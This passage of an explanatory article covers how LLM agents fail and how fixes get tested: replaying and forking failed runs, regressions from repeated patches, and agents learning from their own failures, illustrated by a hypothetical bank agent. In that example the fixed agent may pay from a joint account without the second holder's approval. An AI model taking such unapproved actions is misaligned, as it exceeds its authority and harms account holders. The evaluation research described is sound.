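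Those last two figures are shares of groups of very different sizes. Failed patches made up 52.1 − 11.2 = 40.9% of all issues before training and 97.6 − 22.9 = 74.7% after fine-tuning. Syntax or runtime errors therefore rose from 6.6% of 40.9%, or 2.7% of all issues, to 20.3% of 74.7%, or 15.2%. Their share of failed patches tripled, but the number of issues with these errors rose more than fivefold, from about 13 to about 71. Plausible patches with the wrong solution fell from 74.3% to 55.8% of failed patches, even though their number increased. The next table converts all the published shares into percentages of all issues.

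| Result for the 4B student | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | On-policy distillation | DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved | 11.2% | 22.9% | 23.4% | 27.3% |
| No patch submitted | 47.9% | 2.4% | 1.5% | 2.1% |
| Wrong solution | 30.4% | 41.7% | 47.5% | 45.5% |
| Wrong file | 8.6% | 17.8% | 14.3% | 13.9% |
| Syntax or runtime error | 2.7% | 15.2% | 13.2% | 11.2% |

(The first column adds up to slightly more than 100% because the published shares do.)

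This resembles the bank's fix to step 6. Nearly half of the untrained student's runs ended without a patch, so they couldn't end with a faulty one. Once training got the student to submit more patches, its other weaknesses could show. But the extra submissions explain only part of the increase. At the old rate of errors per submitted patch, submitting patches for 97.6% of issues would have produced errors on 5.1% of issues, and the actual figure was 15.2%. Either the issues that used to end without a patch were harder, or fine-tuning made the student's code worse on issues it could already get through. To tell which, the researchers would need to follow each issue from one version of the student to the next, rather than compare totals. A company would need to do the same after a fix.

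Small sample sizes are also a problem. The paper describes repetitive loops as a weakness of on-policy distillation because they account for 44.3% of the method's runs that ended without a patch, but that is only about three of roughly seven runs.

### Do errors compound in newer agents?

Sinha and colleagues point out that if an agent gets each step right with a fixed chance p and never recovers from a mistake, it has a 50% chance of completing ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps. That is about 69 steps when p is 99% and 693 when p is 99.9%, so a small improvement in accuracy allows much longer tasks. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a similar rule fitted results on research and engineering tasks. Under this rule, an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute that a human expert would need for the task. Doubling the length of a task therefore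 squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks.

In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the assumption of a constant rate. A new analysis of the same kind of data had used a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution. If h is the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, the curve gives the chance of success on a task of length t as

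0.5^((t/h)^k).

A k of 1 gives the constant rate, and a smaller k means the risk of failure falls as the task goes on. The estimates were around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for humans. So agents succeed more often on long tasks than the constant rate predicts, and less often on short ones. On a task four times as long as h, the constant rate predicts 6% success and a k of 0.6 predicts 20%. On a task a tenth as long as h, the predictions are 93% and 84%.

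These data come from METR, an organization that measures AI capabilities, and they compare tasks of different lengths rather than early and late steps of the same run. A falling risk could reflect a mixture of tasks that suit an agent and tasks that don't. If the risk per minute were constant within each task but varied between tasks, the average would still appear to fall with length, because the hard tasks would account for most of the early failures. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives some evidence of such a mixture. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, an agent using GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. METR also warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, which limits what they can show about the strongest agents.

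Rahman and colleagues assembled 2,518 runs from agents using Claude, GPT, Gemini and other models, and human annotators marked the first mistake in each run that had one. For software engineering and computer use, they also had every step labeled as right or wrong. In software engineering, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In computer use, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. Part of this increase must come from hard tasks, which produce many errors whether or not one leads to the next, but the increase seems too large for the errors to be independent.

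If each step's correctness depended only on the previous step's, these figures would give an average streak of 1/(1 − 0.404) = 1.7 wrong steps in software engineering and 2.4 in computer use. That is much milder than the worst case in behavior cloning theory, where one error makes every later step wrong. But an agent can return to sensible steps without repairing the damage. Only 30.5% of the runs with an identifiable first mistake went on to solve the task, and 84.1% of failed runs ended on a step that looked correct by itself. About 43% of failed runs had no decisive mistake and went wrong gradually, so a model built around the first error doesn't describe them.

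Recovery varied widely with the kind of work. After a first mistake, software agents still solved the task 72% of the time, even though their reasoning missed the mistake in 76% of cases. Computer-use agents usually noticed that something was wrong, but solved only 19% of such tasks. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback, since programmers can use tests to find what needs repair and confirm that the repair worked. The tasks surely differed in other ways too. But *ASIWorld* (2026), which tests agents in a simulated survival world, found a similar pattern. Most agents eventually got past errors that the environment reported, although one model repeated a rejected kind of command 468 times while achieving seven successes. The agents did worse at remembering details over long stretches when no error message prompted them.

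The evidence from 2026 therefore weakens the idea that every extra step multiplies the same risk of irreversible failure. It supports a narrower version of compounding, in which a mistake makes further mistakes more likely and the outcome depends on whether the environment exposes the mistake in time. In the theory's terms, the recoverability constant differs between parts of a task, and feedback helps keep it low. The bank's agent used to fail at step 6 with a clear error message. After the fix, it can pay from a joint account without the second holder's approval, and the payment system may report success instead of an error.

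## Can a fix be checked by replaying the run that failed?

The bank's engineers checked their fix by rerunning step 6 on the recorded cases. The check was quick and put nobody's money at risk, but it ended just before the steps the old agent had never reached. Developers use "replay" for several procedures, and what they can learn from each depends on how much of the run they execute again and how much they take from the record.

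In a full replay, the test software returns the recorded output of every model call and tool call, and only the ordinary code between the calls runs. This reproduces a failure exactly. Developers can use it to test a change to that code, such as a new way of formatting the list of accounts. But if the engineers fixed step 6 by editing the prompt, a full replay would still return the model's recorded choice of the savings account.

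In a partial replay, developers run some steps live and take the rest from the record. This can show whether a new guard or an edited prompt produces the right response to a recorded situation, as the engineers' check of step 6 did.

Forking a run means restoring it at a chosen step and letting the agent continue live from there. The tools and the customer, or someone playing the customer, respond to the agent's new actions. Of these procedures, only forking can show what happens after a fix takes effect. It also takes the most resources, and its results can vary between tries.

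### What a recorded incident can test

*Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes a tool that turns a recorded incident into a permanent test by partial replay. Developers mark the points where the agent calls the model, calls a tool or decides which part of the program runs next, and the tool saves the input and output each time a run reaches one. For a test, the developers choose which of these steps to run live. The others return their recorded outputs in order, so the second model call gets the second recorded answer. If new code makes more calls than the recorded run did, the extra call has no recorded output and the test stops with an error. A change in the order of the calls can go undetected if the number of each kind stays the same.

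The tool's benchmark has six small incidents, each with a model call, a tool call and another model call. In one, a customer wants to trade about $1,000 worth of shares, but the agent mistakes the dollar amount for a number of shares and sells 1,000 of them, worth about $190,000. The test replays the first model call from the record and runs the order tool and the last model call live. It failed with the original order tool and passed once that tool had a cap on the value of an order. The other five incidents, which include a payment in the wrong currency and the deletion of a production file, had the same results. When Chawla and Koul replayed every step from the record instead, the test failed even with the fixed tool, because the tool's code never ran.

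They then used mutation testing, deliberately breaking the fixed tools to see how many faults the tests would catch. They made 192 altered versions, called mutants, with small edits such as replacing "greater than" with "greater than or equal to".

| Result | Mutants |
|---|---|
| The tests caught the change | 51 |
| The change affected only outputs that the tests ignore, such as a status label | 31 |
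| No test built from these recordings could catch the change | 110 |

The 110 surviving mutants either changed code that the recorded input never reaches or changed the guard without changing its decision on that input. For example, a guard whose trade cap was raised from $5,000 to $100,000 would still block the recorded $190,000 order. The tests caught every mutant that let the recorded unsafe action through, but they missed more than half of the mutants because each recording contains only one input.

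All six agents also used a fixed stand-in for the model, so the "live" last model call provided no evidence about how a real model responds when a guard blocks its action. A test of this kind at the bank could show that a guard rejects the recorded customer's savings account, but not whether the agent then picks the checking account, tells the customer that their accounts are frozen, or pays from a joint account without approval. The test would still be worth having because it would catch it if someone later removed the guard by accident. It would also take little compute, since the suite of six ran in under four milliseconds without calling a real model.

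### Restoring a run partway

A fork has to restore the agent's whole state, including the environment. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, call an environment forkable if any fixed sequence of actions has the same results, with the same probabilities, from the restored state as from the original. They use forks to train programming agents, and include only tasks that behave consistently in repeated runs. Forking each training run at up to four steps raised the computing time from 188 to 321 GPU-hours.

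For a programming agent, the usual method is to start a fresh copy of the computer environment and rerun the recorded commands up to the chosen step. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, compared each command's output and the changed files with the record, after masking things like timestamps. They restored 70 of 94 runs exactly. The others printed values that really do differ between runs. Gonuguntla (2026), in *The Replay Gap*, restored 707 of 708 forks, but by an easier standard, since she compared only exit codes, which show whether a command succeeded.

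Outside services are harder to restore. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) feed an agent its recorded results up to a chosen step and then reconnect it to the live services. In one case, Wikipedia had answered the original request but rejected the new one because of a request limit. The bank would need a copy of its database as it stood at step 6, a payment system that moves no real money, and a stand-in for the customer. A language model in that role may be more patient or better at explaining itself than the real customer was.

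Developers also have to decide where to fork, and the step that looks wrong in the log may be a poor choice. Shen and colleagues restarted programming agents from many steps of 47 failed runs, about 331 times per run, to estimate the chance of success from each step. They also asked four language models to mark the first mistake in each run, using the same instructions as Rahman and colleagues. The chance of success didn't drop at 66% of the marked steps, and the models picked the step with the largest drop in only 7 of 188 answers. Of the 162 steps marked, 43 came after the agent's chance of success had fallen below about 15%. A human annotator's labels were not obviously better, since 5 of the 10 tested showed no drop.

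The agents in this study were two open models, and their chance of success often depended a little on each of many steps, so there may have been no clear mistake to find. The bank's failure at step 6 is easier to locate because the run ended there with an error message. But if the agent had written down a wrong fact at step 3 that only mattered at step 12, a fork at step 12 could make a good fix look useless.

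### How quickly a log goes out of date

Some companies use software that picks a model for each step of a task, so that cheap models do the easy steps. Developers often evaluate these choices by looking up what each model did in old logs, as if the rest of the run would have been the same. Gonuguntla measured how wrong this can be. She ran a bug-fixing agent on SWE-bench Verified, using either a 4-billion-parameter or a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. She forked each run at 30% and at 70% of its length and let the other model take over. At every fork, she also let the original model continue as a control. The experiment took about 900 runs.

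After an early switch, the first new action differed from the log in 74% of forks when the larger model took over and in 77% when the smaller one did. In the controls, the first action differed in 35% and 6% of forks. From the first difference onward, the new run is no longer the one in the log. The table shows how much of the post-fork log, on average, came before that difference.

| Fork | Same model continues | Other model continues |
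|---|---|---|
| Small model's run, early | 27.3% | 3.2% |
| Small model's run, late | 62.7% | 34.4% |
| Large model's run, early | 73.8% | 8.0% |
| Large model's run, late | 85.8% | 39.4% |

Replaying the log after an early switch would mean evaluating 92–97% of the later decisions in states that never occur. Late switches did less damage, probably because the first model's work was already in the files and fewer decisions remained.

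This measure counts any difference in the text of a command as a divergence, even if the agent only listed the same folder in another way. Two runs that differ early can still end with the same repair, but here the final code changes also differed a lot. Gonuguntla used the second model's own complete run on the same bug as a log-based prediction, and compared its code change with the one the switch actually produced. Their average similarity was between 0.00 and 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. No log-based prediction could have come close to 1, because a model's control runs matched its own original code changes at only 0.31 to 0.53.

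There is much less evidence about success, because these models solved at most 3% of the bugs. Five forks changed whether a bug got solved, all of them after a switch. None of the 359 controls changed this outcome. The log-based prediction missed all three successes that the switches produced and included two that didn't happen. Always predicting failure would have been right about those two.

Gonuguntla ran both models at temperature 0, a setting at which a model should always choose its most likely next token and so repeat itself exactly. The small model's controls still diverged from the log in 90–96% of forks, compared with about half for the large one. The two models used different compressed number formats, so the difference may come more from the serving software than from the models' size. A company that compared a repaired agent's new run with the old log could see many differences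 even if the repair had done nothing.

### What carries over to a smaller fix

Switching models changes the agent's choices in every state, so the figure of 92–97% is too high for most fixes. If a guard acts only in a known set of states, the coupling argument shows that runs which never enter that set are unaffected, so their logs remain good evidence. A prompt edit falls between a guard and a new model, because it may leave most actions the same but still change an early one.

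A log stops being evidence about the new run at the first action that differs from the original run. After that point, replaying the log can mislead, so engineers need a live run. The bank's 120 aborted runs have no log to replay.

A fork also mixes two versions of the agent in one history. In *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026) had one model write the early turns of a conversation and another write the final turn. This changed success on an instruction-following test by between −8 and +13 percentage points, compared with having the second model write every turn. Some models did worse after almost any other model's turns, and some did better.

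If the bank edits its prompt and forks old runs at step 6, it tests the new version on five steps that the old version wrote. That matches conversations already under way at release, but not ones that start afterwards. For a guard that acts only at step 6, this makes no difference, because the first five steps are the same under both versions. For a prompt edit, the engineers should also run the tasks from the beginning.

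### Why reweighting old logs fails over long runs

Statisticians can sometimes estimate how a new policy would do from an old policy's logs, without running the new one at all. The method, importance sampling, counts some logs more than others. If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to take a logged action, that step doubles the weight of the log. Over a whole run, the weight is

w = [new(a₁|s₁)/old(a₁|s₁)] × … × [new(a_T|s_T)/old(a_T|s_T)],

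where new(a|s) and old(a|s) are the probabilities that the two policies take action a in state s. The average of w times the result of the run is then a correct estimate on average, as long as the old policy sometimes took every action that the new one might take.

Suppose the new agent always takes a particular action at each of ten steps, and the old agent took that action half the time. A log matches the new agent only if the old one took the same action at all ten steps, which has a probability of 1 in 1,024. Each matching log gets a weight of 1,024 and all the others get zero. With 1,000 logs, the engineers would expect about one match, so the estimate would depend on a single run. They would have no matches 38% of the time.

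If the old agent never took the new action, no log matches, however many there are. The bank has this problem because the old agent never chose the right account in any log for the customers whose runs failed. Gonuguntla raises both difficulties for LLM agents and adds that their actions are free text. The old agent may have had almost no chance of writing exactly what the new one writes, even when the two texts mean the same thing.

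Reweighting can work when the two versions differ in very few choices. If the old agent had chosen at random between checking and savings at step 6, and both versions behaved alike everywhere else, half of the old agent's logs would match the new version, each with a weight of 2. Those logs would also show what happened next with joint accounts, so searching the archive for runs in which the old agent did the right thing by luck is worthwhile. But the choice has to be random given everything the agent saw. If the old agent chose correctly only for customers with simple accounts, the logs would again cover the wrong customers.

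More elaborate methods make the estimates less noisy by adding a learned model that predicts how a run will end. But where the old agent never took the new action, the estimate depends entirely on that model. Gonuguntla suggests using forked runs to find out which of these estimates are reliable.

### Failures that go away by themselves

If the engineers fork a failed run with their fix in place and it succeeds, the fix may not be the reason. A language model's output is partly random, and the engineers picked this run because it had failed. If an agent succeeds at a task half the time, about half of its failed runs on that task will succeed when repeated without any fix.

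Huang, Narechania and Sinha (2026), in *MASIF*, measured this in systems where several agents work together. They forked each run at a local error, leaving the step unchanged in one set of forks and replacing it with a correction from Gemini 3.1 Pro in the other. The table shows three of their seven configurations. The first two use the MathChat framework.

| System and test | Failures rescued with no change | Failures rescued by a correction | Difference (95% interval) |
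|---|---|---|---|
| MathChat, math word problems (GSMPlus) | 42.1% | 49.4% | +7.3 points (−3.0 to 17.7) |
| MathChat, multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | 1.0% | 42.0% | +41.0 points (28.6 to 53.8) |
| MrlX, web research (BrowseComp-Plus) | 9.5% | 5.8% | −3.7 points (−11.0 to 2.5) |

The corrections account for nearly all of the rescues on the multiple-choice questions and possibly none on the word problems. Someone who looked only at the corrected runs would wrongly think the corrections worked slightly better on the word problems.

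This makes some earlier results hard to interpret. In *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a language model read a failed log, guessed which message was at fault and rewrote it. The agents then continued live from that message. The method turned 18–28% of failed attempts into successes on web research tasks and 49% on GSMPlus, but the main results include no unchanged reruns for comparison. The 42.1% in Huang and colleagues' experiment comes from the same framework and benchmark as the 49%, so much of the 49% could be luck. We can't subtract 42.1% from 49% to find the method's effect, because the two studies may have used different models.

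DoVer accepts a guess about the cause of a failure if at least two of three reruns succeed. If each unchanged rerun had a 42.1% chance of success, an edit that had no effect would pass this test 38% of the time (3 × 0.421² × 0.579 + 0.421³).

Forks can be informative even when they fail. Between 29% and 67% of the guesses on web tasks remained undecided, often because the agents didn't carry out the rewritten instruction. In one case, the web-browsing agent was told to go to the bottom of a page but had no tool for doing so, and scrolled down a single screen. After Ma and colleagues gave that agent a tool for jumping to the bottom and improved its handling of PDF files, it could solve three of the undecided cases.

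How often failures disappear on a rerun depends heavily on the task. Luan and colleagues collected 536 failures on difficult web tasks, and only 6.9% of them succeeded within three complete reruns. Successes were far less stable. Of 54 successful runs, 39 failed at least once when the researchers repeated them three times without changing anything. A team that released a fix and then saw a previously successful task fail might easily blame the fix for ordinary variation.

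One of their examples also shows that a passing score doesn't prove that the original problem is gone. The task was to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve over ten years, but the web pages the agents had extracted didn't contain the data. On a plain rerun, the agents gave the correct answer, 30%, but said they had relied on general weather patterns.

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) includes a control in its scoring. It restores a failed run to the chosen step, replaces the action and lets the same agent continue five times. It then does the same with the original action in place. The score is the difference between the two success rates, which removes luck and any effect of the restart. The study excludes failures that succeed more than one time in five with no change. In the 62 failures it kept, unchanged runs succeeded 3.5% of the time on average, and the best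 of 13 models at choosing a correction scored 51.3 points. Five continuations are enough to detect an effect that large, but a rare failure late in the run requires many more.

The control is simple for the bank's original bug because the old choice always led to an error. The engineers would need the control for the 60 runs that failed later in the task, where an unchanged agent might well succeed on a second try.

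### Which agent should finish the run

An unchanged control is fair only if the same agent finishes both sets of runs. Teams often use something else for the test, such as a stronger model, or the same model with the randomness switched off so that results are repeatable. Liao and Liang (2026), in *Repairs for Whom?*, measured what this costs. They define the net gain of a repair as

R_e(r) = p_e(h, a′) − p_e(h, a),

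where h is the history up to the chosen step, a is the original action, a′ is the replacement, and p_e is the chance of success if agent e carries out the rest. The formula is the no-change control again, with the agent that finishes the run written into it.

In one failed run on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, the best repair was to go to the fridge at step 0 for a 7B model and at step 20 for a 14B model. The larger model already succeeded from step 0 without help, so a repair there did not improve its result.

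In the main experiment, Liao and Liang took failed runs of the 7B model and listed possible replacement actions at three steps of each run. To choose one repair per run, they had the 7B model itself finish five test runs for each candidate. Then they let other evaluators choose, and measured how much worse those choices were for the 7B model. They used separate runs for choosing and for scoring, so that a lucky candidate wouldn't look better than it was.

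| Who finished the test runs | Loss in ALFWorld (chance of success) | Loss in WebShop (reward from 0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| The same model without randomness | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| A model of similar size, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| A larger model, Qwen2.5-14B | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| Later versions of the same model after more training | 0.55–0.60 | Not tested |

The 7B model's own choices gained only about 0.15 in WebShop, a simulated online store, compared with 0.82 in ALFWorld, so the losses in WebShop are more serious than they look. Without randomness, a model tends to repeat its own mistakes, which partly explains the first row. The larger model is a poor guide partly because it often doesn't need help where the smaller one does. But its choices still lost 0.17 in the runs where the larger model usually failed without the repair. When Liao and Liang retested 37 runs where the 7B and 14B models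 had disagreed, each model did better on average with the repair it had chosen.

Running more tests with a model other than the deployed one barely helped. In ALFWorld, twenty test runs per candidate by the 14B model produced repairs about as good as a single run by the 7B model did. Three runs by the 7B model came within 0.02 of the result with five. The bank should therefore test a fix with the exact model, prompt and settings that will serve customers. Otherwise it would miss the problem with the divided bill payment, which a clerk could finish but the agent couldn't.

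### How long a repair stays useful

The largest losses came from later versions of the same agent. Liao and Liang made four new versions of the 7B model by training it for one round on repairs that had worked for it. From the same points in the failed runs, the original model succeeded 12% of the time and the new versions between 21% and 46%. Repairs that gave very different results for the original model gave similar results for the new versions, which made the new versions bad at choosing repairs for the original.

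At 73–82% of 142 positions where the original model had gained at least 0.20 from the best repair, the new versions no longer needed one, because the agent had learned to manage without help. The old repairs were still sound, since even the best action the new versions could find at the same position did no better on average.

Chance could produce a similar result, so Liao and Liang compared two halves of the original model's own test runs. Of the positions that needed repair in one half, only 4% didn't need it in the other. When they replaced the second half with runs from a new version, the figure was 44–51%. On τ²-bench, a test of customer-service agents, 48% of the repairs appeared to have expired after training, even though training hadn't measurably changed the model. Comparing two halves of the unchanged model's runs gave a similar figure, 50%. A company that reviews its old fixes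 after an update therefore needs to compare the results with the old version's own variation, or it may retire fixes that are still needed.

Some knowledge does transfer from one agent to another. In ALFWorld, when the 14B model or Llama only had to choose the best action for a given position, it agreed with the 7B model 86–90% of the time. Those actions were worth 0.68 and 0.73 to the 7B model, compared with 0.72 for its own choices. The candidates included the next move of a planning program with full information about the house, and that move was usually best for all the models. In WebShop, where no candidate was best for all the models, another model's choices were worth 0.10, compared with 0.17 for the agent's own. The models disagreed most about where in the run to step in.

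By the same logic, the bank's rule to use an account that can pay bills should stay correct after a model update, even if the new model no longer needs it. Whether step 6 is still the best place for a reminder depends on the new model.

The deployed agents in the study had only 2 to 8 billion parameters, and stronger agents may need fewer repairs and differ less in where they need them. All four environments were text simulations that the researchers could restore exactly, and the results on expiry come from a single round of training.

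Each repair also replaced one action in one failed run, whereas a released fix acts in every run that meets its condition, including runs that would have succeeded without it. Huang and colleagues also forked successful runs. In MetaGPT, a system in which several agents divide up a task, 98.0% of the successful runs stayed successful when the researchers changed nothing, and 91.7% did when they corrected a local error. The bank's engineers should therefore also fork some successful runs in which their fix would have acted.

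## What happens when fixes accumulate?

A company that keeps an agent in service will fix it many times, and each fix changes the situations in which engineers find the next failure. After a year, the agent might have few failures left, or each release might still introduce as many failures as it removes. Theorists have studied a simpler version of this problem, in which a developer repeatedly retrains a model on data that the model has influenced.

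### When repeated retraining settles

The standard account is *Performative Prediction* (2020), named for predictions that change what they predict. Suppose the bank's agent tells customers how long they will wait for a clerk. If it always quoted zero, the average wait would be 40 minutes. A longer quote deters some customers, so each quoted minute shortens the average wait by b minutes. Every week, the bank sets the quote to the previous week's average wait, the prediction that would have had the lowest squared error that week. The table shows what happens if the first quote is 10 minutes.

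| b | Quotes in successive weeks (minutes) |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10, 35, 22.5, 28.8, 25.6, … |
| 1 | 10, 30, 10, 30, 10, … |
| 1.2 | 10, 28, 6.4, 32.3, 1.2, 38.5, 0, 40, 0, … |

When b is 0.5, the quote approaches 26.7 minutes, and its distance from that value halves every week. At 26.7, the average wait equals the quote, so another update doesn't change it. Such a model is performatively stable, meaning it is the best model for the data it produces. When b is 1, the quote alternates forever and is always wrong by 20 minutes. When b is 1.2, the swings grow until the quote jumps between 0 and 40.

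The general theorem guarantees that retraining converges to a stable model if

ε < γ/β.

Here ε is the most that the data can shift when the model's parameters change by one unit. γ measures how sharply the training loss curves upward around its minimum, and β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change when the parameters or the data change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ. For squared error in a single number, γ and β are equal, so the condition in the bank's example is that b is below 1. If the data respond more strongly than this, or if the loss isn't bowl-shaped, retraining may never settle.

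A stable model isn't necessarily the best one available, because a different model might do better on the data its own deployment would produce. A company could therefore run out of fixes to make and still have a worse agent than it would have had with another design.

The theorem assumes that the loss is bowl-shaped in the model's parameters, which isn't true of neural networks. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) treats the data as depending on the model's predictions instead of its parameters, so it doesn't need that assumption. This also describes an agent's customers better, because they respond to what the agent does and never see its weights or prompt.

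Keeping old data can stop the swings. If the bank averaged all previous weeks instead of using only the last one, the quotes for b = 1 would be 10, 30, 20 and then 20 forever. DAgger gets the same protection by retraining on the pooled data from all its rounds. But pooling can't stop a runaway process in which each change pushes the data further in the same direction.

*Convergence of Value Aggregation for Imitation Learning* (Cheng and Boots, 2018) gives a two-step example. The policy is a single number, x, used as the action at both steps. The action at step 1 moves the system to position θx, and the loss is the squared gap between that position and the action at step 2, (θx − x)². The best choice is x = 0, which makes the loss zero. But the training procedure fits x to the fixed positions from earlier rounds, so each new x is θ times the average of all the earlier ones. If θ is 10 and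 x starts at 1, the next values are 10, 55 and 220, and the loss rises from 81 to about 3.9 million. If θ is 0.5, the values are 1, 0.5, 0.375 and 0.3125, and they keep shrinking toward zero.

The last policy in the series provably converges whenever a general version of θ is below 1. This θ measures how strongly the training problem shifts when the policy changes, relative to how sharply the loss curves, much like εβ/γ. When θ is too large, adding a penalty to the training objective can restore stability. The last policy's convergence matters to a company because customers normally get the latest policy, while DAgger's guarantee covers the best one in the series.

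Neither theorem applies when an engineer edits a prompt after a complaint, because such an edit doesn't minimize a loss over all the data. Experiments on repeated fixing mostly use the same tasks in every round, so they can't show how fixes change the tasks. But they do show that fixes can interfere with each other even when the tasks don't change.

### Fixes that break other tasks

Suppose each fix repairs a share f of the tasks that currently fail and breaks a share r of those that currently work. The success rate stops rising once the gains and losses are equal, at f/(f + r). If f is 10% and r is 5%, the agent levels off at 67%, however many fixes follow. Halving r or doubling f would raise this level to 80%. Real fixes won't have constant rates, but the calculation shows how an agent can stop improving even though every fix does what its author intended.

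Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Trace2Skill*, saw a plateau of this kind with an agent that edits spreadsheets. The agent reads a set of written instructions called a skill, and other copies of the model examine individual runs and propose patches to the skill. In one experiment, a selection procedure tried the most widely supported patches at each of ten steps and added the one that did best on 32 tasks. On a separate set of tasks, one step turned 57 failures into successes and 21 successes into failures, while another repaired 26 tasks and broke 46. Most of the repairs were related to the problem the patch addressed, but most of the new failures were not.

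Some of that unrelated breakage is probably luck, since even an unchanged agent can get different results on the same task. The spreadsheet agent's runs often take more than 30 turns, and its scores with the original skill had a standard deviation of 8 percentage points across repeats. If chance alone decided the direction of each change, a split as uneven as 26 to 46 would occur about 2.5% of the time, so finding one among ten steps isn't very surprising. A split of 57 to 21 would almost never happen by chance. The experiment therefore gives better evidence that patches help than that any particular patch does net harm. Rerunning the unchanged agent at each step would have separated the patch's effects from chance.

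Later patches also tended to repeat earlier ones. Over the ten steps, the procedure kept producing patches on the same few themes, such as recalculating formulas and checking the result, so each new patch on a theme added little.

Ni and colleagues got better results by collecting all the patches before merging them into one revision that favored advice supported by many runs. On the main spreadsheet test, merging patches from failed runs raised the larger of two models from 48.3% to 65.8%, compared with 61.8% for editing the skill after every failed run. The 4-point gap between the two methods is within the normal variation between repeats. The difference was clearer for the smaller model on competition mathematics. Without a skill, it solved 83.3% of the problems. A skill edited after every four runs lowered this to 68.3%, and the merged skill raised it to 88.3%.

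Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *AutoSaddler*, measured repairs and breakage separately over a long series of fixes. Their system changes an agent's harness, which is everything around the model, including prompts, tools and control code. It records what each change fixed and broke, and tests promising changes on tasks outside the batch that prompted them. They compared the full system with a reduced version that had neither the record nor the outside tests. Both versions repaired similar shares of the tasks that the original agent had failed. But among tasks that the original agent had passed, the share that failed fell by an average of 0.24 percentage points per round with the full system and rose by 0.16 points per round with the reduced version. On the final test, which used a simulated smartphone, the original agent scored 53.0%, the full system 62.0% and the reduced version 50.6%.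 The reduced version's 2.4-point drop from the original agent's score is small enough to be chance.

A single patch in round 20 caused much of the damage in the unchecked version. It added a tool for progress messages and forced the agent to use that tool whenever it tried to send an ordinary message. Failures on previously solved tasks rose from 8% to 22%. The full system had produced a similar patch in round 4, but its checks blocked it.

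Park and colleagues also found that code changes and text changes repaired tasks at similar rates (55% and 58%), but text changes caused regressions more often (17% versus 8%). This fits the earlier argument that the effects of a prompt edit are hard to keep local.

### Lessons learned only from failures

Teams that fix reported failures learn mostly from failed runs. In *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how much an agent can improve by learning only from such runs. For each of ten models, they picked tasks that the model had failed three times in a row. The agent worked through these tasks and updated itself after each failure or batch of failures, without being told the right answer or even whether it had succeeded. Depending on the system, it stored its lessons as memories, a skill or changes to the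 harness.

After each update, the researchers let the agent retry the tasks that had prompted it, and they tested the agent at intervals on unseen tasks. Retries succeeded some of the time, but results on unseen tasks mostly stayed flat or fell. On an imitation of the website Reddit, for example, one model solved 11.1% of the tasks it had learned from when it retried them, while its success on unseen tasks fell from 55.6% to 48.1%. That is a drop from 15 to 13 of only 27 tasks, but the same pattern appeared across most models and environments. Among the exceptions, one model improved from 21.6% to 32.2% on unseen tasks in a simulated online store, using a system that keeps a revised skill only if it scores better on separate validation tasks.

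Zhao and colleagues also ran three of the models through 800 household tasks, compared with up to 200 in the main experiment. The agents could still correct some of the failures they had just made, but their performance on unseen tasks didn't keep improving, and in at least one case it declined further.

Many of the lessons were wrong. In one run, the agent had to examine a statue under a desk lamp. It spent 20 steps opening drawers, found the statue on the first shelf, left it there and ran out of steps looking for the lamp. It then stored the lesson that exhaustively searching one kind of container after another had worked well. Human reviewers found that 25% to 53% of updates blamed the wrong cause, depending on the model, the system and the environment.

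Better evidence can improve the diagnosis. Ni and colleagues compared two ways of analyzing the same 33 failures. One analyst model read only the log, while the other could also open the files, see the correct answer and test a correction. Their diagnoses strongly agreed on only four failures and clearly disagreed on 18.

Correct lessons didn't transfer well either. Zhao and colleagues had people check the lessons in five combinations of model, system and environment, and removed every wrong one. In all five, the agents then repaired slightly more of the tasks the lessons came from. On unseen tasks, four of the five did no better than an agent with no lessons, because even the correct lessons were too closely tied to the details of the original task.

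Learning from successful runs gave much larger gains on unseen tasks than learning from failed ones, and a mixture of the two usually fell in between. Telling the agent how the evaluator had judged its failures, or letting it return to a failed task to investigate, also helped less. Failed runs may have helped less because they often stop before the later steps, as the bank's 120 aborted runs did. The comparison is not entirely fair, though, because the successful runs came from different and easier tasks, which may have had more in common with those in the final test.

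### Lessons applied too widely

A lesson that is correct where the agent learned it can also be harmful elsewhere. Suppose the bank's agent learns to ask which account to use whenever a customer has several. Asking helps customers who haven't chosen an account, but it annoys those who have just named one, and the rule may cause the agent to ignore their choice.

Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Agents Remember?*, found that broad lessons without clear conditions did more harm than specific ones, both in cases that only looked similar and in tasks the agent could already do. Some of these lessons became useful once they applied in fewer situations. The paper's method, falsification gating, therefore requires every lesson to specify when it applies, what the agent should do differently, what should happen as a result and how to check it. The system then tries the lesson temporarily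 on three groups of cases:

- 8 cases where the lesson should help
- 16 cases meant to expose overgeneralization, such as ones that look similar but don't meet the lesson's condition
- 16 cases that the agent already solves

The system stores the lesson if the average score in the first group rises by at least 3 percentage points, at most 5% of the cases meant to catch overgeneralization go wrong, and the average damage to solved cases is at most 1 point. If the failures fall in a recognizable subset of situations, the system narrows the lesson's condition once and tests the lesson again.

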